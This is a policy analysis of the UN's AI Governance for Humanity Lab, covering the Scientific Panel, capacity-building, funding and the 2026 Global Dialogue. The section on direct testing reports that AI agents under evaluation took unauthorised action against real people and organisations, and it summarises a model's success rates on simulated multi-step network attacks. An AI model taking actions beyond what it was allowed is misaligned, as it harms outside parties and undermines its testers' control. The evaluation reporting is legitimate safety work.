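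The Panel's members assessed other people's studies but did not repeat them, so Gill exaggerated when he said in a United Nations (2026) release that the realities in the report were now "independently verified". The members acknowledged that they could not yet say whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks would add up across an economy, or how much AI increases the risk that somebody deliberately starts a pandemic.

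A yearly review also dates quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl updated the International AI Safety Report early for this reason, as they explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The Panel plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports, which should help, but its members will still have to wait for others to do the research.

### What direct testing adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does some of that research. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's computer network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.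 The next best model averaged 16.

Reviewers could not have found this result, because it didn't exist until AISI ran the test. They could have learned that earlier models were improving and perhaps guessed that one would soon finish.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment. AISI's staff could see that it got stuck before reaching that equipment, in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems. A reviewer with only the score might have concluded that the model was bad at attacking them.

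The caution proved justified when AISI tested a newer version of the same model. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the original simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three, and the industrial one in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain the rise in the original simulation. The industrial result is more convincing because no model had completed that simulation before. A government that relied on the April findings would have had outdated information within weeks, although the model's name had not changed.

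The tests also have limits. The simulated networks had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. On a separate set of shorter exercises, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to find their limits. Even an experienced tester therefore has the measurement problem that the Panel described. Testing can also cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in July, AI agents under test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute needed its own security team to contain the incident.

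### Should the Lab test models?

Cost is the simplest reason for the Lab not to test AI systems itself. AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, several times the staff that Spain's contribution might pay for in Valencia. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tested more than 30 leading systems in roughly its first two years. A small team would spend its first years building tests that others already have, and would also have to pay for security.

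It would also duplicate work. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the international network of testing institutes met in Seoul to work on common methods. AISI has published several of its tools, which institutes elsewhere can reuse without going through the UN.

The Lab has no legal right to examine a company's models, but it could test them by voluntary agreement, as AISI does with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers cooperate with AISI because they get useful results and trust the institute with sensitive systems. An American developer would probably be more reluctant to give an unfiltered model to an office that serves 193 governments, some of them hostile to one another. The Lab could test open models without permission, since anyone can download them. But AISI found that recent open models performed on hacking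 tests like closed models from four to seven months earlier, so the Lab would be studying abilities that its better-equipped counterparts had already seen.

The case for a UN role is that national institutes work for their own governments. British officials have more reason to ask whether a model can attack a British company's computers than whether it helps criminals defraud people in a language that few British residents speak. The Panel's members found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and gave the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Most countries have no testers of their own, which Urvashi Aneja of the research group Digital Futures Lab called one of the "least-discussed AI divides", ITU reported. Nine countries and the EU founded the institutes' international network in 2024,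 and Kenya was the only African member.

Some governments may also distrust British or American evaluation results, especially those about a Chinese model. In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" as one of six outcomes of the first two Global Dialogues. A common framework could make national results easier to compare and check without requiring a UN laboratory.

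The argument for a UN role is sound, but it doesn't follow that the Lab should run tests. Countries without an institute need someone to test for the risks they care about, and existing institutes could do that if someone told them which risks to test for.

Suppose officials in Tanzania fear that chatbots are helping fraudsters write mobile-money scams in Swahili. The Panel's members could tell them what published research has found about weak safeguards in other languages. A national institute that already has access to the models could add Swahili tasks to its fraud tests, and Tanzanian fraud investigators could help write them. The Lab's staff could put the two sides in touch, agree on what the test report should contain, and compare how Tanzania and its neighbours classify the systems involved. The Tanzanian government would decide what to do about the result.

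A good first step for the Lab would be to design a standard form for test reports. Mythos Preview's results changed with the model version and the computing power testers allowed, so a regulator abroad would need to know both. The form should also record the date, the number of attempts, the languages, which safety filters were on, and whether the developer saw the results before publication. Designing it would be similar to the Lab's existing crosswalk work and would not require access to any model.

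The Lab's study of companies could also help the Panel, whose members plan a brief on whether AI governance measures work. They could use the findings if García Robles's staff can show which company procedures catch problems and which only produce paperwork. Since the Panel's members are supposed to assess research, they would need a published method and enough detail to judge it, not just anonymous remarks from a workshop.

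ODET could also state plainly on the Lab's web page that its staff do not check whether AI systems are safe. Otherwise, a health minister who had read only the Spanish announcement might assume that the Lab had examined the model her hospitals were about to buy.

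## Helping countries put AI governance into practice

The Lab's job also includes "supporting implementation across regions and sectors", according to UN ODET's launch release, which doesn't explain the phrase. In a rich country, implementation mostly means giving new work to regulators who already have lawyers and engineers, while in a small or poor country all of it may fall to two or three officials who also handle broadband and cybersecurity. The UN calls outside support with this work capacity-building, which means helping a country acquire the staff, skills, institutions and equipment it needs to use and govern AI.

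In 2024, 59% of United Nations member states (about 114 countries) had no national AI strategy, according to Stanford University data that Guterres cited in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a UN report to the General Assembly. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84%. Many governments that did have a strategy had no clear plan for carrying it out.

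### Six steps for a government with few specialists

Officials first have to find out which AI systems public bodies already use. Few are labelled as AI. A hospital buys a scanner that marks suspected tumours, a tax office gets a fraud score in a software update, and a clerk pastes letters from the public into a free chatbot without a contract. A team of three officials can't list everything, so they would do best to start with systems that affect benefits, policing and health care. A page on each is enough if it names the supplier, the decisions the system influences and the person who can turn it off.

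Next they work out which existing laws apply. Suppose a welfare ministry's software wrongly flags a widow's pension claim as suspicious, and staff stop her pension. In many countries, administrative law already entitles her to a reason and an appeal. The government may not need an AI act to protect her, but it does need software whose results a clerk can explain. The review will also reveal gaps, such as an appeals law that covers only decisions made by "an officer" and so may not cover those made by software.

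Then the government has to put an institution in charge. A small country may not have enough specialists to staff a new agency like Spain's AESIA, so it could give the job to its data protection or telecoms regulator and leave medical products with the health regulator. The institution in charge needs the power to demand documents and suspend a system. It shouldn't be the ministry that buys most of the software, because that ministry would be inspecting its own purchases.

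Purchasing rules are probably the most useful step for a country that imports its AI, because a supplier that could ignore a small country's law still wants the contract. The contract can require test results in the languages people speak, warning before updates, access to logs and compensation for damage. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further at a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, when she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off an AI company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

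A hospital can use such a switch only if it can keep working without the system, so the contract also needs a fallback plan. The other difficulty is that small countries have little bargaining power. A large supplier can refuse special terms for Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would find the same terms harder to refuse if 20 governments asked for them.

Incident reporting comes next. A nurse who notices that a translation app has given the wrong dose needs to know whom to tell, and someone has to read her report and warn other clinics. Small countries gain the most from sharing these reports. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses and a country uses the product 20,000 times a year, it should expect to see one case in five years. Twenty such countries sharing reports on a common form should expect to see four cases a year, which is enough to notice a pattern.

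Training is the last step, although officials will need some of it from the start. GIZ, Germany's development agency, teaches officials in five modules how to run a regulatory sandbox, assess the impact of an algorithm and buy AI systems. These are the right subjects, but the reported results are less convincing. According to Guterres's report, over 87% of graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A single official doesn't implement a national strategy, and governments that were already writing one had the most reason to send people. Without a comparison group, the figure is weak evidence of what the course achieved.

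Outside help matters most where one piece of work can serve many countries, or where a country lacks a rare skill. Foreign experts can draft purchasing clauses and an incident form, and show officials how to test a product. They are much less useful for deciding which ministry should give up power to a new regulator. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, a summary of the July meeting in Geneva, similarly lists evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting as the areas where developing countries need help. CADE's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls for implementation-focused UN AI governance process* reports that the Policy Network on AI also asked the Dialogue for practical mechanisms for countries with few resources.

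### Who gets to shape the work

In April, García Robles warned about inclusion that is formal but not substantive (La Moncloa, *Ana García Robles to head the UN's AI Governance for Humanity Lab*, 2026). Her warning also applies to the Lab's own research, because a study of AI governance can unintentionally leave out poorer countries.

Researchers can leave countries out as soon as they decide what to collect. If they compare national AI strategies, they exclude more than half of the UN's members, including most of the poorest. Those countries still have laws on privacy, medicines and public contracts that apply to AI. Researchers who read only English, French and Spanish would also miss a decree that exists only in Khmer or Amharic.

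Travel narrows the group further. A two-day workshop in Valencia can take an official from the Pacific away for most of a week, not counting the time spent getting a visa, and her ministry may have nobody to cover for her. Linda Bonyo, who runs the Lawyers Hub in Nairobi, complained in July that even well-meant discussions of AI governance take place disproportionately in Geneva. Moving some of them to Valencia doesn't help her much, because she would still have to travel to Europe.

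The choice of experts matters too, because organisers tend to invite people they have already met. A professor from Lagos who teaches in London may know a lot about AI but little about what a Nigerian state government can make a supplier do. Experts who see only a nearly finished draft can correct facts about their countries but cannot change what the study is about. They might have preferred, for instance, to start with mobile money fraud instead of the high-risk categories that European lawyers worry about.

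It isn't clear how well the Lab does on any of this. ODET described the people at the launch workshops as AI governance experts, industry practitioners, researchers and policymakers, but didn't say which countries or regions they came from. The Spanish government gave only the total number of participants. According to ODET, the Lab publishes its reports on its own website, which would be the natural place to list contributors. The Lab is also "open to collaboration" across regions, according to the launch release. An open invitation mostly draws people who have time to respond, so the staff would have to seek out the others.

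The Global Dialogue had a much wider reach, with 163 countries represented in Geneva. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of them had never taken part in any discussion on AI. That can't be literally true, because the General Assembly had already adopted resolutions on the subject, so he presumably meant smaller forums like those in the Advisory Body's count. Still, representation in Geneva is a formal kind of inclusion. The Spanish government's announcement in April set a higher standard for the Lab, which was to strengthen the Dialogue "from within the regions and communities" that global governance should reflect. Workshops in Nairobi or Jakarta would begin to meet that standard, particularly if local officials chose the subjects.

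### The help that already exists

UNESCO has the best-known programme, a "readiness assessment" that helps governments act on its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. A national team completes a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. The team consults officials, companies and civil society, and UNESCO publishes a report with recommendations. The assessment measures how prepared a country's institutions are but doesn't test any AI system.

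Chile was the first country to complete one, in 2023. The assessors found that Chile's laws on personal data and cybersecurity were out of date (the data law was from 1999) and recommended updating them. They also recommended revising the national AI policy, which was then two years old. In May 2024 the government published a new version of the policy and sent Congress a bill that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU does. UNESCO announced that Chile had followed its recommendations. Congress also passed new cybersecurity and data protection laws.

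UNESCO probably deserves some credit for the policy and the AI bill, which came soon after the assessment. It deserves less for the other two laws, because both bills were already in Congress when the assessment began, and the data protection bill dated from 2017. Chile is also a high-income country with a science ministry that could act on the recommendations. A government with only three specialists could receive the same report and have nobody to draft the bill.

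In July 2026 ODET agreed to work with the African Telecommunications Union (ATU), the African Union's specialised agency for telecoms, on AI skills and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). UN ODET dates its announcement 3 July. Ojuokaiye (2026), in *Africa Moves To Close AI Gap*, reported that the two signed a memorandum of understanding the following week, during the AI for Good summit in Geneva. They plan to coordinate policy, share knowledge and give technical assistance to governments writing AI strategies.

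Neither account gives a budget, a list of countries or a role for the Lab. A memorandum of this kind normally commits the parties to cooperate and leaves funding for later. This one could still be useful to García Robles, because the ATU works with the telecoms ministries and regulators that many small African countries might put in charge of AI. Her staff could send these offices draft purchasing clauses through the ATU, which they already know.

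African officials had plenty of other offers that summer. ITU sent all its African member states a questionnaire on their AI needs and asked for answers by 26 June. It also planned to launch a joint programme with UNESCO on AI skills for the public sector on 7 July. The UN Development Programme has two assessments of its own. On 28 July AI for Good (2026) announced an "AI for Good Lab", run under ITU, which offers developing economies policy support and skills. People will surely confuse it with the Lab in Valencia. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated training centres for a UN-supported network.

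Each of these programmes is reasonable, but together they could take up much of the time of the few officials they are supposed to help. A year earlier, UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) had proposed a global hub to coordinate technical assistance on AI. The Lab is too small to be that hub, but its staff could at least begin with what governments have already told UNESCO, ITU and the UN Development Programme instead of adding another questionnaire.

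### Billions for the fund, millions for the Lab

Guterres's 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Those in tier 0 have unreliable power and internet connections, few specialists and usually no strategy. Countries in tier 1 have basic computing facilities in a university or ministry and are trying out AI in fields such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries build large models themselves. To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. The poorest countries can rarely borrow for this, because investors expect too little return.

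He therefore proposed a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and aim to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. In a February 2026 speech, published by the United Nations, he set the target at $3 billion. The 2025 report counts 92 vulnerable states, which are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. If the fund were split equally among them, each would get about $11 million to $33 million.

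In November the fund was still a proposal, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Raising the money will be hard. One of his ideas is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. His model is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At the same pace, an AI fund would take over 20 years to reach $3 billion. Technology companies could also refuse to pay or stop at any time, whereas governments made the airline charge compulsory.

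The fund would be about 300 to 900 times as large as Spain's 3 million euros, the only money known to be connected with the Lab. The Lab mainly produces advice, while the fund would help to buy computers, but 3 million euros is still too little for any large programme in individual countries.

If the Lab tried to help 20 countries, Spain's roughly 1.3 million euros a year would come to 65,000 euros per country, or a third of the cost of one mid-level professional. Six staff working 220 days a year each have 1,320 days in total. If they spent a third of that time on implementation and the rest on interoperability and companies, they would have 440 days for implementation, or 22 per country. The figures below are rough guesses at how long each job would take.

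| Job | Days per country | Days for 20 countries |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI systems in 15 ministries | 75 | 1,500 |
| Review the laws that apply to them | 40 | 800 |
| Send two people for a week, with preparation and a report | 20 | 400 |
| Write one set of purchasing clauses for everyone | | 150 |
| Write one incident form, with instructions | | 100 |
| Hold four regional workshops for five countries each | | 120 |

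The inventories would take the entire team more than a year of full-time work. A single visit to each country would use nearly all of the 440 days. Flights and hotels at 3,000 euros a person would add 120,000 euros, more than half the cost of a post.

The clauses, the form and the workshops together take 370 days. That leaves 70 days for questions, or three and a half per country. After the first year, the clauses and form would need only occasional revision. The staff could manage this if each government does its own inventory and legal review. Governments that can't would need help from UNESCO, a development agency or the fund, if it ever opens.

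### Are rules any use without computing power?

Some people would spend the money on other things first. They argue that a country without computing power, data or trained engineers has little AI to govern and no way to check whether anyone obeys its rules. A minister who can afford only one more employee might well hire a network engineer before an AI regulator. Guterres said in July that a third of humanity was still offline, although ITU's summary of that month's Dialogue gives the figure as nearly a quarter. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital technology, told the Dialogue that "people don't want better AI, they want better jobs, better health".

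Countries need to govern AI even if they never train a model, because they are already buying it. Their banks, hospitals and tax offices import AI, often inside other products, and somebody has to decide on what terms. Chatham House describes many countries as having to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. That is a governance decision, and officials have to weigh the risks of each option. The owner of a proprietary system can change it or withdraw it from abroad. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids that risk, but it may have no supplier to call when the model fails.

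Supervision also needs less computing power than the objection assumes. To check a health chatbot in a local language, a ministry needs people who speak the language and access to the product. At three minutes an answer, two nurses could each mark the same 500 answers in a combined 50 hours. Their marking might well show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice about pregnancy, though it wouldn't reveal whether the chatbot could help someone break into a computer network. The Scientific Panel's brief on capacity-building, published on 22 November, also recommends that countries test AI in their own languages to find out where it is inadequate or unsafe.

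The objection is stronger on skills. A government needs people who can write the 500 questions, understand the supplier's answers and know when to reject a product. Copying the EU's AI Act achieves very little if nobody is hired to enforce it. For most countries in tier 0, a few pages of purchasing rules would be a better start than a long AI law. They shouldn't wait for a data centre before writing them, because a ministry that signs a five-year deal in 2027 without a right to see the logs may have no way to get that right until 2032.

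## Getting the Lab's work into UN decisions

A ministry can copy purchasing clauses from the Lab without asking UN headquarters. Getting many governments to agree on something, such as a common form for reporting AI incidents, is harder. For that, the Lab's work has to go through the UN's political process, and the Lab's staff control only the first part of that process.

The white paper and the insights report can affect a UN decision only if several other people choose to use them. UN ODET promised only "analytical contributions" to the first Global Dialogue. Spanish officials described a more direct role, saying, according to La Moncloa, that the Lab's reports would "feed into the decisions of the UN General Assembly".

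| Step | Who decides | How a paper can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop in Valencia | The Lab's staff pick the subjects and the guests | The experts agree on nothing definite |
| Expert paper | The contributing experts, then ODET as publisher | It comes out late, or where few delegates look |
| Global Dialogue | The co-chairs plan the sessions; delegations choose what to raise | No delegation mentions it |
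| Co-chairs' summary | Two ambassadors | They leave it out |
| General Assembly text | Member states | No state puts the idea in a draft, or negotiators take it out |

ODET states in a disclaimer that the papers carry the experts' views and not necessarily the UN's. The experts can therefore criticise a government's rules without causing trouble for the Secretary-General, but a delegate who dislikes a proposal can dismiss it as only the experts' opinion.

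Delegates also had much to read besides the papers. The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings. At ten minutes each, a diplomat would need 250 hours to read them, or about six working weeks. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website has a page of "insights" from the submissions, and whoever wrote it strongly influenced which points busy delegates saw.

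The Lab has one advantage over other contributors. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a catalogue entry for the co-chairs' summary, lists ODET as the UN entity behind the summary, so García Robles's superiors were probably in touch with the people who drafted it.

The co-chairs are responsible for the summary and don't need every delegation to approve its wording. A General Assembly resolution, by contrast, starts as a draft proposed by a member state. Diplomats from interested countries go through it line by line, and the Assembly adopts it by consensus or by vote. An expert paper has no formal status in these negotiations, so someone from a national delegation has to put its idea into the draft. Spain would be the obvious sponsor for an idea from the Lab.

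Even a General Assembly resolution may change little. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's work on military AI. Guterres said in 2019 that international law should prohibit machines that can kill without human involvement. The General Assembly has since adopted resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons, but governments are still discussing a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

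The UN has nevertheless adopted at least one outside proposal. Hickok, Rotenberg and their co-authors belong to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy and research group. While the Advisory Body was preparing its report, the group sent it a five-point plan that included an international panel to monitor AI's effects on society. The Advisory Body recommended such a panel, governments included it in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created it within a year.

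Hickok and colleagues say that their plan informed the recommendation. Many other people were proposing a panel at the time, often modeled on the UN's climate panel, so the plan may have made little difference by itself. Still, the Lab's staff can learn from how the idea spread. Governments had heard it from several sources before anyone asked them to vote on it.

### Two days in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU (2026) reported that Tammsaar hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference at which governments signed the UN Charter.

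The programme looked more like that of a large conference. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists an opening ceremony on the first morning, an hour for the Scientific Panel's report, two hours for governments and an hour for a mix of governments, companies and other groups. Two hours is enough for 40 governments to speak for three minutes each. In the afternoon, the sessions on AI's opportunities and on the divide between rich and poor countries ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. The session on safety and interoperability, the one closest to the Lab's work, was the next day.

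Sources differ on how many people attended. UN ODET gives the same figures as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Higher figures appear in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!; *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS; and *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

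| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| UN ODET and CADE | More than 3,000 | 163 |
| EJIL: Talk! | More than 4,200 | Nearly 170 |
| EEAS | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |
| Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung | Around 4,000 | More than 170 |

The scholars cite the UN's FAQ page, so the UN seems to have published two counts. One may cover everyone who registered and the other only those who attended. The higher country figures may also include people from countries that sent no official delegation. ODET's count is safer to use because it is more detailed, with separate figures for national leaders (six), ministers (over 60) and outside organisations (over 1,000).

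All 193 member states could have attended the Geneva forum, but by ODET's count 30 did not. Brookings nevertheless describes it as the first AI forum in which all 193 took part.

### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar issued their summary, 18 pages long, on 8 September. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network sets out:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that governments weigh the risks and that countries build their own capacity instead of only gaining access.
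- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, so countries need "inclusive and interoperable approaches", and the UN is a distinctive place to work on them.

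The last of these is the most useful to the Lab because García Robles's staff can quote it when they ask a government to help with a crosswalk. But a government can endorse interoperable approaches without changing any of its forms. None of the co-chairs' four areas is as specific as Costa Rica's proposal at the same meeting, which named five parts to advance before the next Dialogue.

The agreement on human rights is also weaker than it sounds. The EJIL: Talk! analysis of delegations' statements found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The analysis concludes that governments are divided over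 the need for an approach based on human rights.

That may read too much into short speeches. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, and Japan has signed most of the main human rights treaties, so leaving the words out does not necessarily mean they oppose them, though it does not show that they agree either. If a country proposed a General Assembly text requiring human rights assessments for AI, the co-chairs' summary would be a poor guide to who would support it.

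Delegates left several larger questions open, including what to do first and where governments should deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. Brookings reports that governments were the only group in the consultations to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The legal scholars found very little in the statements about where to deal with threats to peace and security.

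The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* praised the Dialogue's organisers for including so many people and for the place they gave human rights. But it criticised "a glaring lack of clarity" about the meeting's purpose and its relationship to other events, such as India's AI summit in February and the one Switzerland will host in 2027.

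Some announcements in Geneva were more concrete, but they came from Guterres, not the delegations. Hickok and colleagues list a child safety pledge, a capacity-building network, the Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. A Secretary-General can launch these without a vote, though governments and companies have to join or pay for them. This is a shorter route for the Lab than a resolution. Gill could take an incident form to the Secretary-General, who could invite willing governments to try it.

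### What happened to the Lab's two papers

Some of the Lab's work reached the meeting. Gill referred to its findings during the interoperability session, according to the UN's published transcript, and Chatham House described the Lab's proposals on interoperability a month later, so some version of the white paper was probably circulating by the summer. ODET presumably submitted both papers, as it had promised, but nothing public confirms this, and nobody is known to have mentioned the insights report in Geneva.

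It is also unconfirmed whether either paper has been published. Neither was among the nine items on UN ODET's publications page on 9 September, or on its news page later that month. UN ODET had added a tenth publication by 11 November.

That publication is probably not from the Lab. It may be the report Guterres issued in September on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity, which was on UN ODET's AI governance page by 1 October and was not among the nine publications of 9 September. It could also be the Scientific Panel's brief on the break-in at Hugging Face. ODET says that the Lab publishes its reports on its own website, so their absence from ODET's list does not prove that the Lab never released them.

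Whether the co-chairs cited either paper is unconfirmed. The UN Innovation Network and CADE published short accounts of the co-chairs' summary that list its main themes but don't mention the Lab. Interoperability is one of those themes, but the EU and Costa Rica had both argued for it and it was on the agenda before the Lab opened, so it would very likely have been in the summary without the Lab's work.

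The General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel partly to inform the Dialogue, so the Panel's members had an hour in the plenary on the first morning and a report that delegates could download beforehand. The Lab's staff had no such slot and depended on Gill to bring up their work. That makes publication more important for the Lab than for the Panel. Delegates need to be able to find the Lab's papers to quote them, and an ambassador who wants to use a paragraph in a resolution needs a dated text.

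### Who wants what from the UN

Supporters of a UN role mostly base their case on its membership. Sánchez told the UN in September 2025 that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and defended the organisation as a legitimate place to build global consensus, according to La Moncloa. Hickok and colleagues consider the UN already a leading force in AI governance based on human rights. Some policy experts at the Brookings meeting in July saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for Global South governments to influence AI governance.

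Many of these supporters accept that a forum that includes every country is slow. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the openness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it harder for governments to agree on anything of substance. Smaller groups such as the G7 can move faster, but regulators in countries outside them, such as Kenya, have little reason to adopt their texts.

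In January the same centre, NYU's Center on International Cooperation, proposed six outcomes for the first two Dialogues: the evaluation framework, the interoperability mechanism, a declaration on AI and the integrity of information, a framework for capacity and access, guidelines for governments' own use of AI, and a paper on how the various institutions could fit together. The centre always expected this to take more than one meeting, so it is too early to call the plan a failure. But the four areas of convergence do not commit governments to any of the six outcomes, and only two days of formal meetings are left.

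Civil society groups have also pressed for stronger protection. Global Partners Digital (2026) described a submission to the Dialogue that blamed gaps in regulation for mass surveillance and discriminatory automated decisions. It called for continuing risk assessments, transparency requirements and a way for people harmed by AI to get a remedy. It also identified the environmental impact of AI infrastructure and working conditions in AI supply chains as subjects that need more attention before governments can agree on them.

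These groups can fairly worry that interoperability lets people discuss rules while avoiding rights. A crosswalk that lists only what companies must file would not show whether a rejected job applicant can appeal. The Lab's staff could address this by adding a row for remedies. Governments that did not mention human rights in Geneva might object to the heading, but would find it harder to object to a factual entry about their own law.

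Civil society groups have their own access to the co-chairs. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by the Global Network Initiative, describes a meeting that the Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi held right after the Dialogue at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. People from civil society, universities, companies and international bodies, many from outside the rich countries, heard from the co-chairs there. A meeting like this would be a good place for the Lab to show a draft to people who will later lobby delegations about it.

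#### The United States

The US government wants as little AI regulation as possible, at home and abroad. President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). An order he signed in June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release and rules out compulsory licences.

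The United States took part in Geneva, but at working level. Brookings reports that Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

The Lab's work should bother the US government less than most UN proposals. A crosswalk adds no duties, and an American company that sells software in Spain and South Korea already has to follow the rules in both places. The company would save money if one file satisfied both regulators. American officials might object that a UN table of rules makes it easier for other countries to copy those rules. That is probably true, since one of the Lab's purposes is to help governments that lack specialists.

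The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so other governments could adopt a text over its objections. They may prefer not to, because many also work with Washington through Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new members joined it in June, including the EU and Costa Rica, which had just spent a year and a half promoting the UN process. Governments clearly see the two as compatible, but a small country that relies on the US for chips may hesitate to sponsor a resolution that annoys Washington.

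#### China and the EU

China's government presents itself as a champion of international cooperation on AI and is building its own organisation to promote that cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a way to help countries develop their own abilities and narrow the "intelligence gap", not as an exclusive club.

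Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and thought the event was more about appearances than commitments. Some suggested that China had helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy.

Gill spoke in Shanghai the same week and called for cooperation based on science, inclusive policy and capacity-building, according to UN ODET. He was right to go, because the two organisations will be trying to win over many of the same governments. If the Chinese organisation starts publishing model rules, officials in those countries will need to know how they compare with European ones, and the Lab would be a more neutral place to ask than Brussels or Shanghai.

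The EU's position is the closest to the Lab's remit. In the consultations, its representatives asked the Dialogue to focus on responsible innovation, human rights, capacity-building and stronger interoperability between frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. In Geneva, Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, argued for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

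These aims can conflict. A government that wants to avoid a race to the bottom will accept another country's paperwork only if the rules behind it are strict enough, and the EU's standard for that is its own AI Act. Governments that suspect this may be wary of the Lab's papers because of the EU's enthusiasm for interoperability and Spain's funding. ODET could reassure them by having two governments from outside Europe present the Lab's next paper.

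### What could change in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. Its co-chairs have a harder task than López and Tammsaar had. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. This means they have to ask governments to accept shared wording instead of summarising what governments said.

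This gives the Lab a better opening, because someone has to supply the wording. A paper with three usable sentences on incident reporting would help a co-chair more than a long survey of the world's AI laws. It also helps that the diplomats who negotiate General Assembly texts work in New York all year.

The Lab has little time to influence the New York meeting. The consultations for Geneva lasted six months, and the same period before New York would begin in early November 2026. A Lab paper published in April would reach most delegations after they had settled their positions.

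Brookings writes that the May meeting will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, but the Compact schedules that review for the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Governments could therefore use what they agree on in May in the review. They will also have to decide whether to continue the Dialogue, since its current mandate covers only one more meeting. A resolution to extend it is the General Assembly text on AI governance most likely to mention the Lab. Spain could propose a line asking the Lab to prepare comparisons for future Dialogues, which would give it the formal role it now lacks. Another government could object to giving that job to a unit that one country pays for.

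The participants in July's Brookings meeting doubted that the Assembly would produce anything of substance in the autumn unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when somebody misuses a downloadable model. One speaker thought the UN would do best by coordinating the bodies that already exist. That role suits the Lab rather well, but it depends on those bodies taking part.

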